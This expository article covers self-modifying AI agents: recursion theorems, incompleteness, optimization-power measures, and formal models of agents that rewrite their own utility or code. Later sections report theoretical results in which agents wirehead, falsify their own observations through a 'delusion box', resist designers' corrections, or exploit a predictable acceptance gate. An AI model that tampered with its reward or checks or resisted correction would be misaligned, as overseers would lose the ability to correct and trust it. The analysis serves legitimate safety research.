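# Self-Reference in Judging an Agent That Can Rewrite Its Own Program

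## Programs, self-reference and formal proof

A self-modifying agent is a program that acts on an environment and can change its own code. Any such change, including full replacement, is called a rewrite, and the program that runs afterwards is called the successor. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised models of goal-directed systems, want to know how good such an agent is and whether it can tell that a rewrite will make it better. Both questions involve self-reference, because what the agent achieves depends on its successors, and its successors depend on its judgements about them. The tools for handling this come from computability theory and mathematical logic, and most date from the 1930s.

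Take a program A that runs a warehouse for 100 days and earns one point a day. On the first morning A can replace itself with B, which earns two points a day. That looks like an easy choice, but B has its own rule for accepting replacements: it switches to anything that beats it in a two-day trial. After ten days a third program turns up, C, which earns five points a day for three days and nothing after that. A would have turned C down. B takes it, and the whole run brings in 20 + 15 = 35 points, where A alone would have made 100 and B, had it never met C, 200. (Even the 35 assumes that C does not hand over to something better in its turn.)

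So B's score on a measure of quality depends on how it judges other programs as well as on how it runs a warehouse. If the rewrite changes only part of A's program, B may inherit A's judging code. A's evaluator, the part that estimates scores, then has to predict what the same evaluator will later output about a candidate that nobody has written yet. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) describe the practical version, in which an agent proposes a code patch, a new prompt or a new checkpoint for itself, and an automated gate, which must halt with an answer, accepts or rejects it.

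### Programs as numbers

A program is a finite text, and any finite text can be read as a number by treating the bytes of the file as the digits of one long numeral. A program can therefore take another program, or itself, as input. We write run(p, x) for the output of program number p on input x. A single program, called the universal program, computes run(p, x) for every p and x, much as an interpreter runs any script.

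Sometimes run(p, x) has no value because the program loops forever. Waiting cannot establish this, since a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next one, and no general method can always decide whether a program will stop. The proof goes back to Turing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a version of it. Suppose a program called *halts* could always correctly determine whether run(p, x) has a value. We could then write a program d that, on input n, calls *halts* on the pair (n, n), loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When d runs on its own number, it stops if *halts* predicts that it will loop and loops if *halts* predicts that it will stop, so *halts* is wrong either way. Higuchi (2025) notes in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that the contradiction comes from assuming a procedure that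 always decides whether the universal program will stop, not from the universal program itself.

Different texts can also compute the same function. If a program gains one line that adds 7 to the result and another that subtracts 7, its number changes but its outputs do not. Repeating this gives every computable function infinitely many program numbers. Moser and colleagues call a score extensional when it depends only on the function a program computes, and their general impossibility proof assumes an extensional score. A score that counts running time is not extensional, and neither is the score an agent earns in an environment that reads the agent's source code and reacts to it.

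### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program cannot get its own text by having a copy pasted in, because the copy makes the program longer and is then out of date. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, describes the same difficulty in an engineering problem. Before two servers exchange secrets, each checks the other's code by comparing a fingerprint of that code with an expected value. If each server's code has to contain the other's fingerprint, writing in the first fingerprint changes the second, which changes the first, and so on without end.

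Stephen Kleene had removed the difficulty in 1938, in a theorem that he stated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* remark, with little explanation. Let f(x, y) be any computable function of two inputs, possibly one that sometimes runs forever. Then there is a program number n such that, for every y,

run(n, y) = f(n, y).

If one side of the equation runs forever, so does the other. We can think of f as a set of instructions for handling a program text x and an input y, which *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) calls a "blueprint". According to the theorem, some program carries out the blueprint with its own text as x.

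The proof needs one auxiliary function. Let fix(a, b) take a two-input program a and return the number of the one-input program that has b already filled in as the first input. This is a plain text edit and it always halts. Now write a program that, on inputs x and y, first computes fix(x, x) and then computes f(fix(x, x), y). Call its number a, and let n be fix(a, a). Then

run(n, y) = run(a, a, y) = f(fix(a, a), y) = f(n, y).

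These steps are not circular. The program n contains a, along with a recipe for producing n from a, so it does not need to contain a copy of itself.

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists the self-recognising program among the applications of Kleene's theorem. Let f(x, y) be 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. The theorem then gives a program that outputs 1 on its own text and 0 on every other input. With f(x, y) = x, it gives a program that prints its own text. Programmers write such programs by hand and call them quines. A quine contains a string and a short procedure that inserts a quoted copy of the string into the string itself, which reproduces the program's whole text without opening its file.

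Imamura solves the fingerprint problem with a tool that packs the code of all the servers into one block of data, which every server carries. The packed code has gaps where the servers mention one another. Any server can then rebuild the source of any other, byte for byte, and compute its fingerprint. In a heavier version, each server must first rebuild the other's whole machine image, which took about 100 times as long as fingerprinting the source alone. The method works on ordinary software, and Imamura interprets the theorem to mean that "self-reference never stands in the way of implementation". The same holds for an agent and a successor that need to refer to each other.

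A contradictory blueprint does not produce a paradox. Let f(x, y) be run(x, y) + 1. The theorem gives a program n with run(n, y) = run(n, y) + 1, which no number satisfies. But the program calls itself and needs the result before it can add 1, so it runs forever and neither side of the equation has a value. A contradiction arises only if we also require the program to always return an answer, which people do want from an evaluator.

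The theorem has an equivalent form about rewriting programs. Let f be any procedure that always halts and turns program numbers into program numbers. Then some program n computes the same function as program f(n), though their texts may differ. For example, if f(n) = n + 1, the texts always differ, but two neighbouring programs somewhere in the list still compute the same function. So no such procedure improves every program if the score is extensional, meaning that it depends only on the function a program computes.

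### Theories, proofs and what they can state

An agent that cannot run its successor to the end might still prove something about it. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, explicit enough that a program can check whether they are used correctly. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. Checking a proof always halts, but searching for one may go on forever. An agent can carry a formal theory as a component, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved the change beneficial.

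How far such a proof can be trusted depends on the theory used. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. If a consistent theory T, strong enough for basic arithmetic, proves that a program never halts, then the program never halts. If it did, the finished run, written out step by step, would give T a proof that it halts, and T would contradict itself. But consistency does not guarantee that a program halts when T proves that it *does*, because no finite run can refute that claim. An agent with a consistent but unsound theory could therefore prove that its successor will finish the job, hand over control, and get a successor that runs forever. To rule this out, T needs at least a limited form of soundness called Σ₁-soundness, which means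 that it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that...", where a program can check each number in turn.

A theory of arithmetic T can also express facts about its own proofs. The same coding trick assigns a number to every formula and every proof, and ⌜S⌝ denotes the number of a sentence S. A program can then decide whether number x codes a proof in T of the formula with number y, and arithmetic has a formula for this relation, Prf(x, y). The provability predicate, Prov(y), is the formula "some x satisfies Prf(x, y)". Whenever T proves S, T also proves Prov(⌜S⌝), because some number x codes the proof of S and T proves Prf(x, ⌜S⌝) for that x.

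The diagonal lemma is the counterpart here of Kleene's theorem. For any formula A(x) with one gap, there is a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if A(⌜D⌝)". Higuchi proves it by the same method as above, putting a formula's own number into its gap. If A is Prov, the lemma gives a sentence H that T proves equivalent to Prov(⌜H⌝), which is how "this sentence is provable" is expressed in a theory. It is not obvious whether H is true, but Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking the word "this" too literally, since the lemma shows that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they have the same meaning.

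Kurt Gödel used the opposite sentence, G, which T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), and hence the negation of G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. The proof formalizes the previous paragraph's argument inside T. Let Con(T) be the sentence that T does not prove 0 = 1. The reasoning "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G" is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves that Con(T) implies G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

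The theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. Adding the sentence "T proves 0 = 1" to T as a new axiom produces a consistent theory, because T cannot prove Con(T). The new theory is unsound because it proves that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in T will eventually halt, although the program never halts.

A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, and mathematicians have good arguments for the consistency of many theories. The second theorem therefore does not make T's consistency doubtful or unknowable, though popular accounts tend to exaggerate the result. The theorem also depends on expressing provability in the ordinary way. J. Barkley Rosser found an artificial predicate that picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one if T is consistent, and T does prove the matching "consistency" statement. For an agent, though, the ordinary version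 is the one that matters. If the agent believes only what T proves, it cannot establish even that a successor reasoning with T will never prove 0 = 1.

### Evaluators outside and inside the agent

Whether the evaluation is circular depends largely on who computes the score. An outside evaluator is not part of the agent's program. Examples are the warehouse owner who reads 35 off the ledger on day 100 and a mathematician who defines B's score as the total on that day. For them, the chain from A to B to C is a long, non-circular computation. An outside definition of the score need not be computable. Moser and colleagues allow a true score that no program can compute, and they distinguish it from the certifier, the procedure that must halt and accept or reject.

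An inside evaluator is part of the agent. In the warehouse, it is the code in A that had to choose on the first morning. It must be computable and answer in time. A rewrite can alter it, and its answers help cause the outcome it is estimating.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) draws a related contrast between two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures without ever thinking about his own brain. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is inside the world she acts on, is made of the same stuff, and can change herself. Her theory of the world has to include self-evaluation, which Alexei could leave out of his theory of the game.

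Existing self-modifying systems rely heavily on outside evaluators. Zhang and colleagues reviewed recent systems built on language models and found that even the most elaborate, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, depend on external benchmarks and human-written criteria. Models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often got worse. These findings are about present systems and don't settle what an inside evaluator could do in principle.

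Moving the evaluator outside does not permanently remove the self-reference either. If a candidate's text includes a copy of the gate's code, then by Kleene's theorem the candidate can compute what the gate will answer about it and act on that answer. Moser and colleagues describe such a gate as a predictable part of the environment that the proposer of the rewrites can exploit. C needed much less than this to get past B, because it only had to do well for two days.

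## What optimization power measures

The warehouse could be scored in points because its owner had already decided what a point was worth. To compare programs across different tasks, researchers need a unit that isn't tied to any one task. Some use optimization power, which is how far a process pushes outcomes up a given preference ordering compared with a stated baseline. The best-known way to quantify it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

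### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Take a finite set of equally likely outcomes and an ordering that ranks them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, including that one, and divide by the size of the whole set. The optimization power, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share:

OP(x) = −log₂( number of outcomes ranked at least as high as x ÷ number of all outcomes ).

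If some outcomes are more likely than others, the share becomes the probability that the baseline (what would happen without the optimizer) produces something at least as good as x. The worst outcome gets 0 bits, an outcome in the middle of the ranking gets 1, and each additional bit halves the probability. A probability of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. Real optimization achieves outcomes that are far less likely under the baseline, so the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

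The formula uses only the ranks of outcomes, so a program that beats the next-best possibility by one point gets the same number of bits as one that beats it by a thousand, if their outcomes hold the same rank. The size of the set also matters. If we take a set of 1,024 outcomes and add 1,024 that are worse than all of them, each original outcome gains one bit, even though no program has performed better. One commenter on the post complained that the number seemed to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else.

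Other commenters objected that the measure leaves out effort. The formula does not include the number of trials, so an exhaustive search that finds the best outcome after a billion years gets the maximum score. It also gives the same score to a program that climbs a single hill and one that finds the highest of many peaks, if their end points are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he was only adding up a measure over outcomes, not describing how hard the space is to search by a particular method. He reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization across many domains.

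Luck is a more serious problem for scoring programs, because the formula scores a single outcome. A program that picks at random from 1,024 distinct outcomes lands in the top four once in 256 tries, and then scores at least 8 bits. Its average score is about 1.4 bits, so a program that does no optimizing still averages above zero. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimizer, since it measures how surprising the outcome would be without one. A commenter compared this to the misuse of p-values in statistics. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries. To judge the program, we also need to know how likely it was to produce this outcome.

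### A score for a whole policy

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the program's general way of acting. An agent is a function π, its policy, that takes the whole history of actions and observations so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each action. An environment μ answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total that π can expect in μ. The universal intelligence of π is

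Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments of this kind. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 11 bits has half of that.

An example from Legg and Hutter shows how Υ differs from a score based on one outcome. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or no?". Whoever answers yes gets the note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, and the players don't know this. Any intelligent player will have learned by then to say yes. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. Judged by that outcome alone, the dim player does better. The intelligent player still scores higher on Υ, because worlds in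 which yes keeps paying have shorter descriptions than worlds with a special rule for the thirteenth note, and so carry more weight.

The weights also explain why the chess computer Deep Blue does badly. It excels in one fairly complex environment but is useless in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation.

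We also have to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 cycles they are 900 and 936. A program that starts by looking for a better successor is like the explorer, so its rank depends on when we stop counting. Legg and Hutter avoid a separate rule for this by capping the total reward, which makes the timing of rewards part of each environment.

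Most criticism of Υ concerns the weights. No program can compute K, so Legg and Veness (2011) used an approximation for the practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. K also depends on the reference machine, the universal program that runs the descriptions. Changing the machine lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for K itself but matters a good deal for the weights, because 10 extra bits shrink an environment's weight 1,024-fold. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. He also proved a No Free Lunch result, in which all agents tie when every environment counts equally, for a finite version of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supported tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejected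 the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that justifies the weights. Without that appeal, it is hard to justify these particular weights, and equal weights can't replace them if all agents then tie.

### A baseline, an ordering and an agent that stays put

Both measures assume a baseline, a fixed preference ordering, and an agent that remains the same thing during measurement. Yudkowsky's formula uses the probabilities of the outcomes as an explicit baseline. The weights in Υ play a similar role by fixing in advance which worlds count as typical, but Υ doesn't specify the score an agent would get without trying. Some environments give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so each adds the same amount to every agent's score.

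*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires that a measure of a person's power need no prior distribution over rewards, reflect steering rather than luck, have a meaningful zero and one, and support an index of loss. POWER, which averages the best achievable value over a prior on rewards, does not separate steering from luck, because it is high wherever rewards are plentiful regardless of what the agent does. Υ has the same weakness. Empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into future states, separates steering from luck. It uses no reward at all, so it does not measure whether the agent gets what it wants. Ordering by dominance alone leaves many pairs unranked, so it does not give a single number.

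Yudkowsky takes the preference ordering as given, while Legg and Hutter set it through a reward signal. That signal comes from the environment, so the agent cannot change what is rewarded by editing its own code.

The agent must be fixed, but it can still learn, because its policy π covers every possible history. A program that rewrites itself can also count as one policy, as long as the rewrites depend only on the history. Υ then scores the starting program together with all its successors. This no longer works once the environment can change the code, since the actions may then no longer come from π. *Embedded Agency* calls models like this one, which place the agent outside the world it acts on, "dualistic". The standard example is AIXI, the uncomputable agent that attains the highest possible Υ. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, replaced this set-up with a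 measure for agents that the environment computes and can modify.

### Four bits, five bits or eight

Suppose a task has 1,024 equally likely outcomes. A program that didn't modify itself would reach an outcome that 64 of them match or beat, counting the outcome itself. That is 1/16 of all outcomes, so the program would score 4 bits. Before starting work, however, the program considers 32 possible successors and switches to the best. Choosing one candidate out of 32 scores 5 bits. The successor then reaches an outcome that only 4 match or beat, which is 1/256 of all outcomes, so it scores 8 bits.

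Which figure counts as the program's optimization power depends on the baseline we choose. The figures do not combine in any simple way. The 4 and 5 bits add up to 9, not 8, and the 5 bits come from counting successors, while the 4 and the 8 come from counting outcomes.

The answer is 8 bits if the baseline is a random outcome. An observer who sees only the task and the result would get this figure, which describes the lineage as a whole. If the baseline is the unmodified program, the rewrite gains 8 − 4 = 4 bits, because it narrows the target from the top 64 outcomes to the top 4. The second comparison is the useful one for a program deciding whether to rewrite itself, since it would otherwise continue unchanged.

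Measured against a random choice of successor, the program's choice is worth 5 bits, provided that only one of the 32 candidates does this well. A program that picked its successor at random would have matched the result once in 32 tries, while an outcome picked at random would have matched it once in 256. The list of candidates was therefore already worth 3 of the 8 bits, and the credit for those belongs to whoever drew it up. If a programmer had cut the list down to the one best successor, the program's choice would have been worth 0 bits and the outcome still 8.

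The 5-bit figure also depends on the program's evaluator having ranked the successors correctly. If the evaluator had picked the tenth best by mistake, the optimization power would have been only about 1.7 bits, whatever the evaluator estimated.

Repetition widens the gap. If the successor does ten independent tasks of this kind and scores 8 bits on each, the improbabilities multiply and the lineage's total is 80 bits, all following a single choice worth 5. Yudkowsky describes the same split with Deep Blue, whose programmers had to optimize the machine only once, while the machine had to optimize every game separately. He adds that people tend to be no more impressed by all of a program's solutions together than by the writing of the program. That is a reasonable way to assign credit for a rewrite, but a poor way to predict what the successor will do.

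*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses as its baseline the distribution over outcomes we expect if we do not act or if we take some default action. In the example, suppose the default is to run the unmodified program, and that program always ends at the same outcome. The baseline then gives anything better zero probability, so the successor's share is zero and its score is infinite. We got the 4 bits only by subtracting one score from another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) starts from a distribution that gives every state some probability, which avoids this problem when the set of states is finite. It treats optimizing power as an input, a number k for how hard an optimizer pushes. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and it approaches the maximum as k grows without limit. The target does not depend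 on k, so the model does not cover rewrites that change the target.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous when an agent can replace itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists several reference values from the literature, including an agent that performs a "no-op" action, an agent that does no optimization, and one that always hands the decision to a human, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021. Research on side effects also uses baselines, but to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. In the warehouse, an idle building earns nothing, program A on its own earns 100 points, and the run in which A gives way to B and B to C earns 35. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the rewrite counts as a gain of 35 points, relative to idleness, or a loss of 65, relative to A.

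### Preferences that the rewrite can change

So far the ordering of the 1,024 outcomes has stayed the same, but a rewrite could also make the successor value them all equally. If its utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, gives each one the highest possible value, the successor will judge itself perfectly satisfied. It scores 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, because it ranks all 1,024 outcomes as high as the one it gets.

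A subtler rewrite gets around this by having the successor adopt an ordering that ranks whatever is about to happen first. Only one outcome in 1,024 then matches or beats the result, so the successor gets the maximum score of 10 bits without doing any work. An outside observer has some protection against this. Yudkowsky considers a random-looking string produced by 30 coin flips and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that attributing preferences to a mind is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Describing a wish for one particular string takes about as much text as the string itself, so it doesn't shorten the description. By that test the 10 bits disappear, since it takes about 10 bits to state which outcome the successor favours. The agent's own evaluator, which decides on the rewrite, has no such protection unless somebody builds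 it in.

Keeping the original preferences does not guarantee that a program keeps its abilities. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) describes a "simpleton gambit", in which an agent can get an extremely high reward, more than it could earn in any other way, by turning itself into a program that can only repeat one default action. *Universal agents and utility functions* calls this a Faustian deal. Orseau and Ring use it to discuss four kinds of agent modelled on AIXI, in an environment that can read but not change the agent's program.

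The four agents differ in what they count as utility and in how they weigh the future. Their definitions, which Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, set out, determine what kind of offer could tempt each of them:

- A reinforcement-learning agent counts the reward that arrives from the environment. A simpleton on maximum reward collects as much as anyone can, so the agent gains by accepting.
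- A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the moment it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and the value of that moment halves with every step of delay. It gains if the deal brings the goal sooner than its own efforts would. Afterwards it has no use for its abilities.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its next observation is the one that a fixed method of prediction expected. This method is part of the utility function and does not depend on the agent's later actions, so a world that turned monotonous would pay a simpleton in full.
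- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time. Monotony is worthless to it. Only a stream of observations more informative than anything it could find for itself would make the deal worthwhile.

For all four, accepting a genuine offer is by definition better than refusing, and LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility-maximizing agent would accept. It adds that an agent which wrongly believes it is facing the gambit ends up with very little, since it can no longer act. The agent must therefore decide by predicting what will happen once it can no longer correct a mistake. We might want a score to measure both how good the outcome is and how capable the program is, but these differ after a genuine gambit. The outcome ranks at the top of the original ordering, so it gets the maximum number of bits, even though the remaining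 program could not achieve anything by its own efforts.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

If an agent's utility function can change, the agent needs a rule for which utility function to use when evaluating the future. *Universal agents and utility functions* describes three agents with different rules. The first uses its current utility function, the second evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, and the third uses its final utility function to evaluate everything that came before.

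Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove what follows from different rules. Each action in their model combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step. The agent picks a policy by its name, for example a program text. An action cannot contain the policy itself, because a policy assigns an action to every history, so the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and no agent can choose them. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. They measure performance by applying the original utility function to what actually happens after all the rewrites.

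Let u_now be the current utility function and u_next the one the agent has just chosen, and let π_now and π_next be the corresponding policies. The value of an action is then an expectation E over what the environment does next:

- hedonistic: E[ u_next + γ · (value of going on with π_now) ]
- ignorant: E[ u_now + γ · (value of going on with π_now) ]
- realistic: E[ u_now + γ · (value of going on with π_next) ]

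Under the hedonistic rule, the agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Under the ignorant and realistic rules, it scores every moment with its current utility function. Under the realistic rule, it also takes into account that its successor will choose the later actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Let γ be 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. Suppose that, by the original utility function, good play scores 0.5 a step and a program that no longer optimizes for chess scores 0.1. The rewrite takes effect from the next move.

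| Value function | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its utility function |

The hedonistic agent actively seeks the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is optimal for it, and they note that this holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its successors will act. Foresight does not help because the agent judges outcomes by its successor's utility function. In the worst case, the agent goes on to care only about surviving, so that it can keep enjoying its perfect score.

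The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself, but it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it does to its code. It may therefore damage itself by accident, with arbitrarily bad results. Designers who think of an agent as separate from its environment will typically build this kind of agent.

By the theorem, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic rule, then every successor that actually runs chooses actions just as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current program still acts optimally, and consider a successor that would act badly after some observation. The model gives every possible observation a positive probability, so the bad reaction lowers the expected value of switching. Switching is then strictly worse than going back to the first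 policy, so an optimal program will not switch. The same argument applies to the next program in the line. The agent can still adopt a rewrite that only makes the code faster, which would be hard to arrange if the utility function punished all self-modification.

Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also concluded that an agent would keep its utility function, but it allowed rewrites only if they strictly increased value. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their theorem covers agents that break ties in any way. They point out that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents, so it is little reassurance to know that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself.

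Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the realistic rule is the performance measure written as a recursion. The result therefore depends mostly on its assumptions. The first policy must already be optimal, which means it correctly values everything its successors will do, including their choices of further successors. A real program could only estimate this value. The agent must also know which of its actions modify it and how, and nobody else may change its utility function. The theorem covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a successor may be badly prepared for histories that its own choices rule out.

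Another assumption, modification independence, matters most for self-reference. It requires that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the environment's responses depend on the rewrites themselves. A rewrite can affect the world through the new program's actions, but the environment must not respond to the code itself. The simpleton gambit violates this assumption because it rewards the agent for having become a simpleton. The theorem therefore does not protect an agent against the gambit, and the realistic rule recommends accepting a genuine offer because the original utility function prefers the result.

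The theorem also does not prevent an agent from falsifying the inputs to its utility function while leaving the function itself unchanged. The chess program, for example, could alter the software that reports who has won. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent change its own observations. They argue that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold is 2/3 when r = 0.5. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself the observations that signal success, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to keep observing the real world, since it cannot learn anything from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau also remark that the Gödel machine would not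 prevent an agent from using the box. Its proof requirement blocks only rewrites that are not useful by the present utility function, and the box is useful by that function.

Everitt and colleagues claim only that a realistic agent will not tamper with its goals, so their result does not settle the older worry about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward. They reserve that term for tampering with evidence or reward, which they treat in a separate paper. In 2013, Yampolskiy had concluded in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, against the opinion of many others, that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving optimizers above a certain capacity.

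Designers may not always want those goals to last, either. If they specified the original utility function wrongly and try to correct it, the realistic agent will resist, because by its present standard the correction makes the future worse. It may also drop any habit of exploring that lowers its expected utility, even if exploring would reveal that its beliefs about the world are wrong. If an agent is supposed to learn its goals over time, and learning would change its initial utility function, the realistic rule favours a successor that has stopped learning.

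## How the agent's program enters the environment

Everitt and colleagues' theorem depends on modification independence, the assumption that the world responds only to what a program does, not to its code. This assumption fails on real computers, because anyone with access to the machine can read, copy or change the code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring drop the assumption in stages. They first move the agent's code into the environment, then have the environment run it. At each stage they give a formula for how good a program is.

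### A program that outputs its successor

They begin by combining the Legg–Hutter measure, which averages a program's reward over all computable environments, with Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality. Legg and Hutter put no limit on computing time, and AIXI, the agent their measure ranks highest, would compute forever without acting. Russell fixed a machine and asked which program does best on it. The program runs for a short slice, say a hundredth of a second, and continues in the next slice from where it stopped. If it has no action ready at the end of a slice, the machine takes a default action.

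Orseau and Ring's first agent has a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed number of bits, which must hold both its code and its working memory. On each turn it reads the latest observation and outputs an action together with the program that will run on the next turn. It keeps no other record of the past, so an observation is lost unless the program writes it into its successor. The agent therefore rewrites its program on every turn, though the successor may be an exact copy, a copy with one more observation in it, or something completely different.

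Let πₜ be the program that runs on turn t, and h the history of actions and observations before that turn. The value of πₜ is then

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) · Σ ρ(o′ | h, a) · [ γₜ · u(h, a, o′) + V(πₜ₊₁, (h, a, o′)) ].

The first sum runs over all pairs of an action a and a next program πₜ₊₁, and the second over all new observations o′. The other symbols have these meanings:

- o is the last observation in h, and πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) is the probability that the current program outputs a and πₜ₊₁ after reading it.
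- ρ(o′ | h, a) is the probability that the environment responds with o′. Orseau and Ring treat ρ as a weighted mixture of all the environments that might be the real one.
- u(h, a, o′) is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the history after this turn.
- γₜ is the weight of turn t. The weights of all turns add up to 1, which keeps the total finite.
- V(πₜ₊₁, (h, a, o′)) is the value of the next program, given the longer history.

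The value of a program includes the value of its successor, which includes the value of the next one, and so on without end. The best program is the one with the highest V before the first turn. To achieve this, it must choose good actions within its limits and also good successors. Someone who knows ρ can approximate V from outside by counting only a finite number of turns, since the error is at most the combined weight of the turns left out.

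The agent's code is not yet part of the environment. The probability of the observation o′ depends on the history and the action, but not on which program produced the action. Two programs that take the same actions therefore face the same observation probabilities, even if their code differs.

### Code that the environment can read and write

In the next version, the program still proposes a successor, but the environment receives the proposal and returns the program that will run next. It may return the proposed program, an altered one or a useless string. The formula is nearly the same, but πₜ₊₁ is now part of the environment's output, so ρ determines its probability. Orseau and Ring call this space embedding, because the agent's code and memory now occupy space in the environment. An idealised machine outside the environment still runs the code, instantly and without limits.

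The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read the agent's action from its memory and write the next observation directly into its program. The agent can also make predictions about its own code, for example that humans will update it to work with new sensors. Orseau and Ring point out that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can make such a prediction, even in principle. The closest equivalent for a Gödel machine would be a special protocol in which outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is better.

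In 2011, Ring and Orseau had already let the environment change the agent's program, which it could only read in the version Orseau and Ring used for the simpleton gambit. This makes the agent mortal and gives the environment a new way to punish it. In one example, the environment leaves the agent alone when the agent takes action 1, but deletes its program for one turn when it takes action 0. An agent that gets a utility of 1 on every turn that its original code is intact will never try action 0 again once it considers this environment likely enough, so it will not find out if the punishment has stopped.

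Mortality also changes how we should expect a reinforcement-learning agent to behave when it can falsify its observations with a delusion box. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only program that could replace the agent is a simpleton that always takes the same action and gets no reward. The agent can give itself the maximum reward on every turn, so it can lose only its code. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of the agent whose only goal is survival. They present this as an argument, not a theorem, and allowing more replacement programs could weaken it.

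Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, found that when the environment can alter the agent's memory of the past, in some environments the agent can behave optimally only by acting at random.

### An agent that the environment computes

In space embedding, the agent still runs on an unlimited computer outside the environment. Orseau and Ring therefore propose space-time embedding, in which the environment carries out the agent's computations. The agent no longer needs a separate limit on its computing steps, because the environment determines how much computing gets done. The agent may also be able to improve its own hardware through its actions.

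To get the new formula, they let ρ produce both the proposed successor and the program that takes its place. They then merge these two operations into a single turn:

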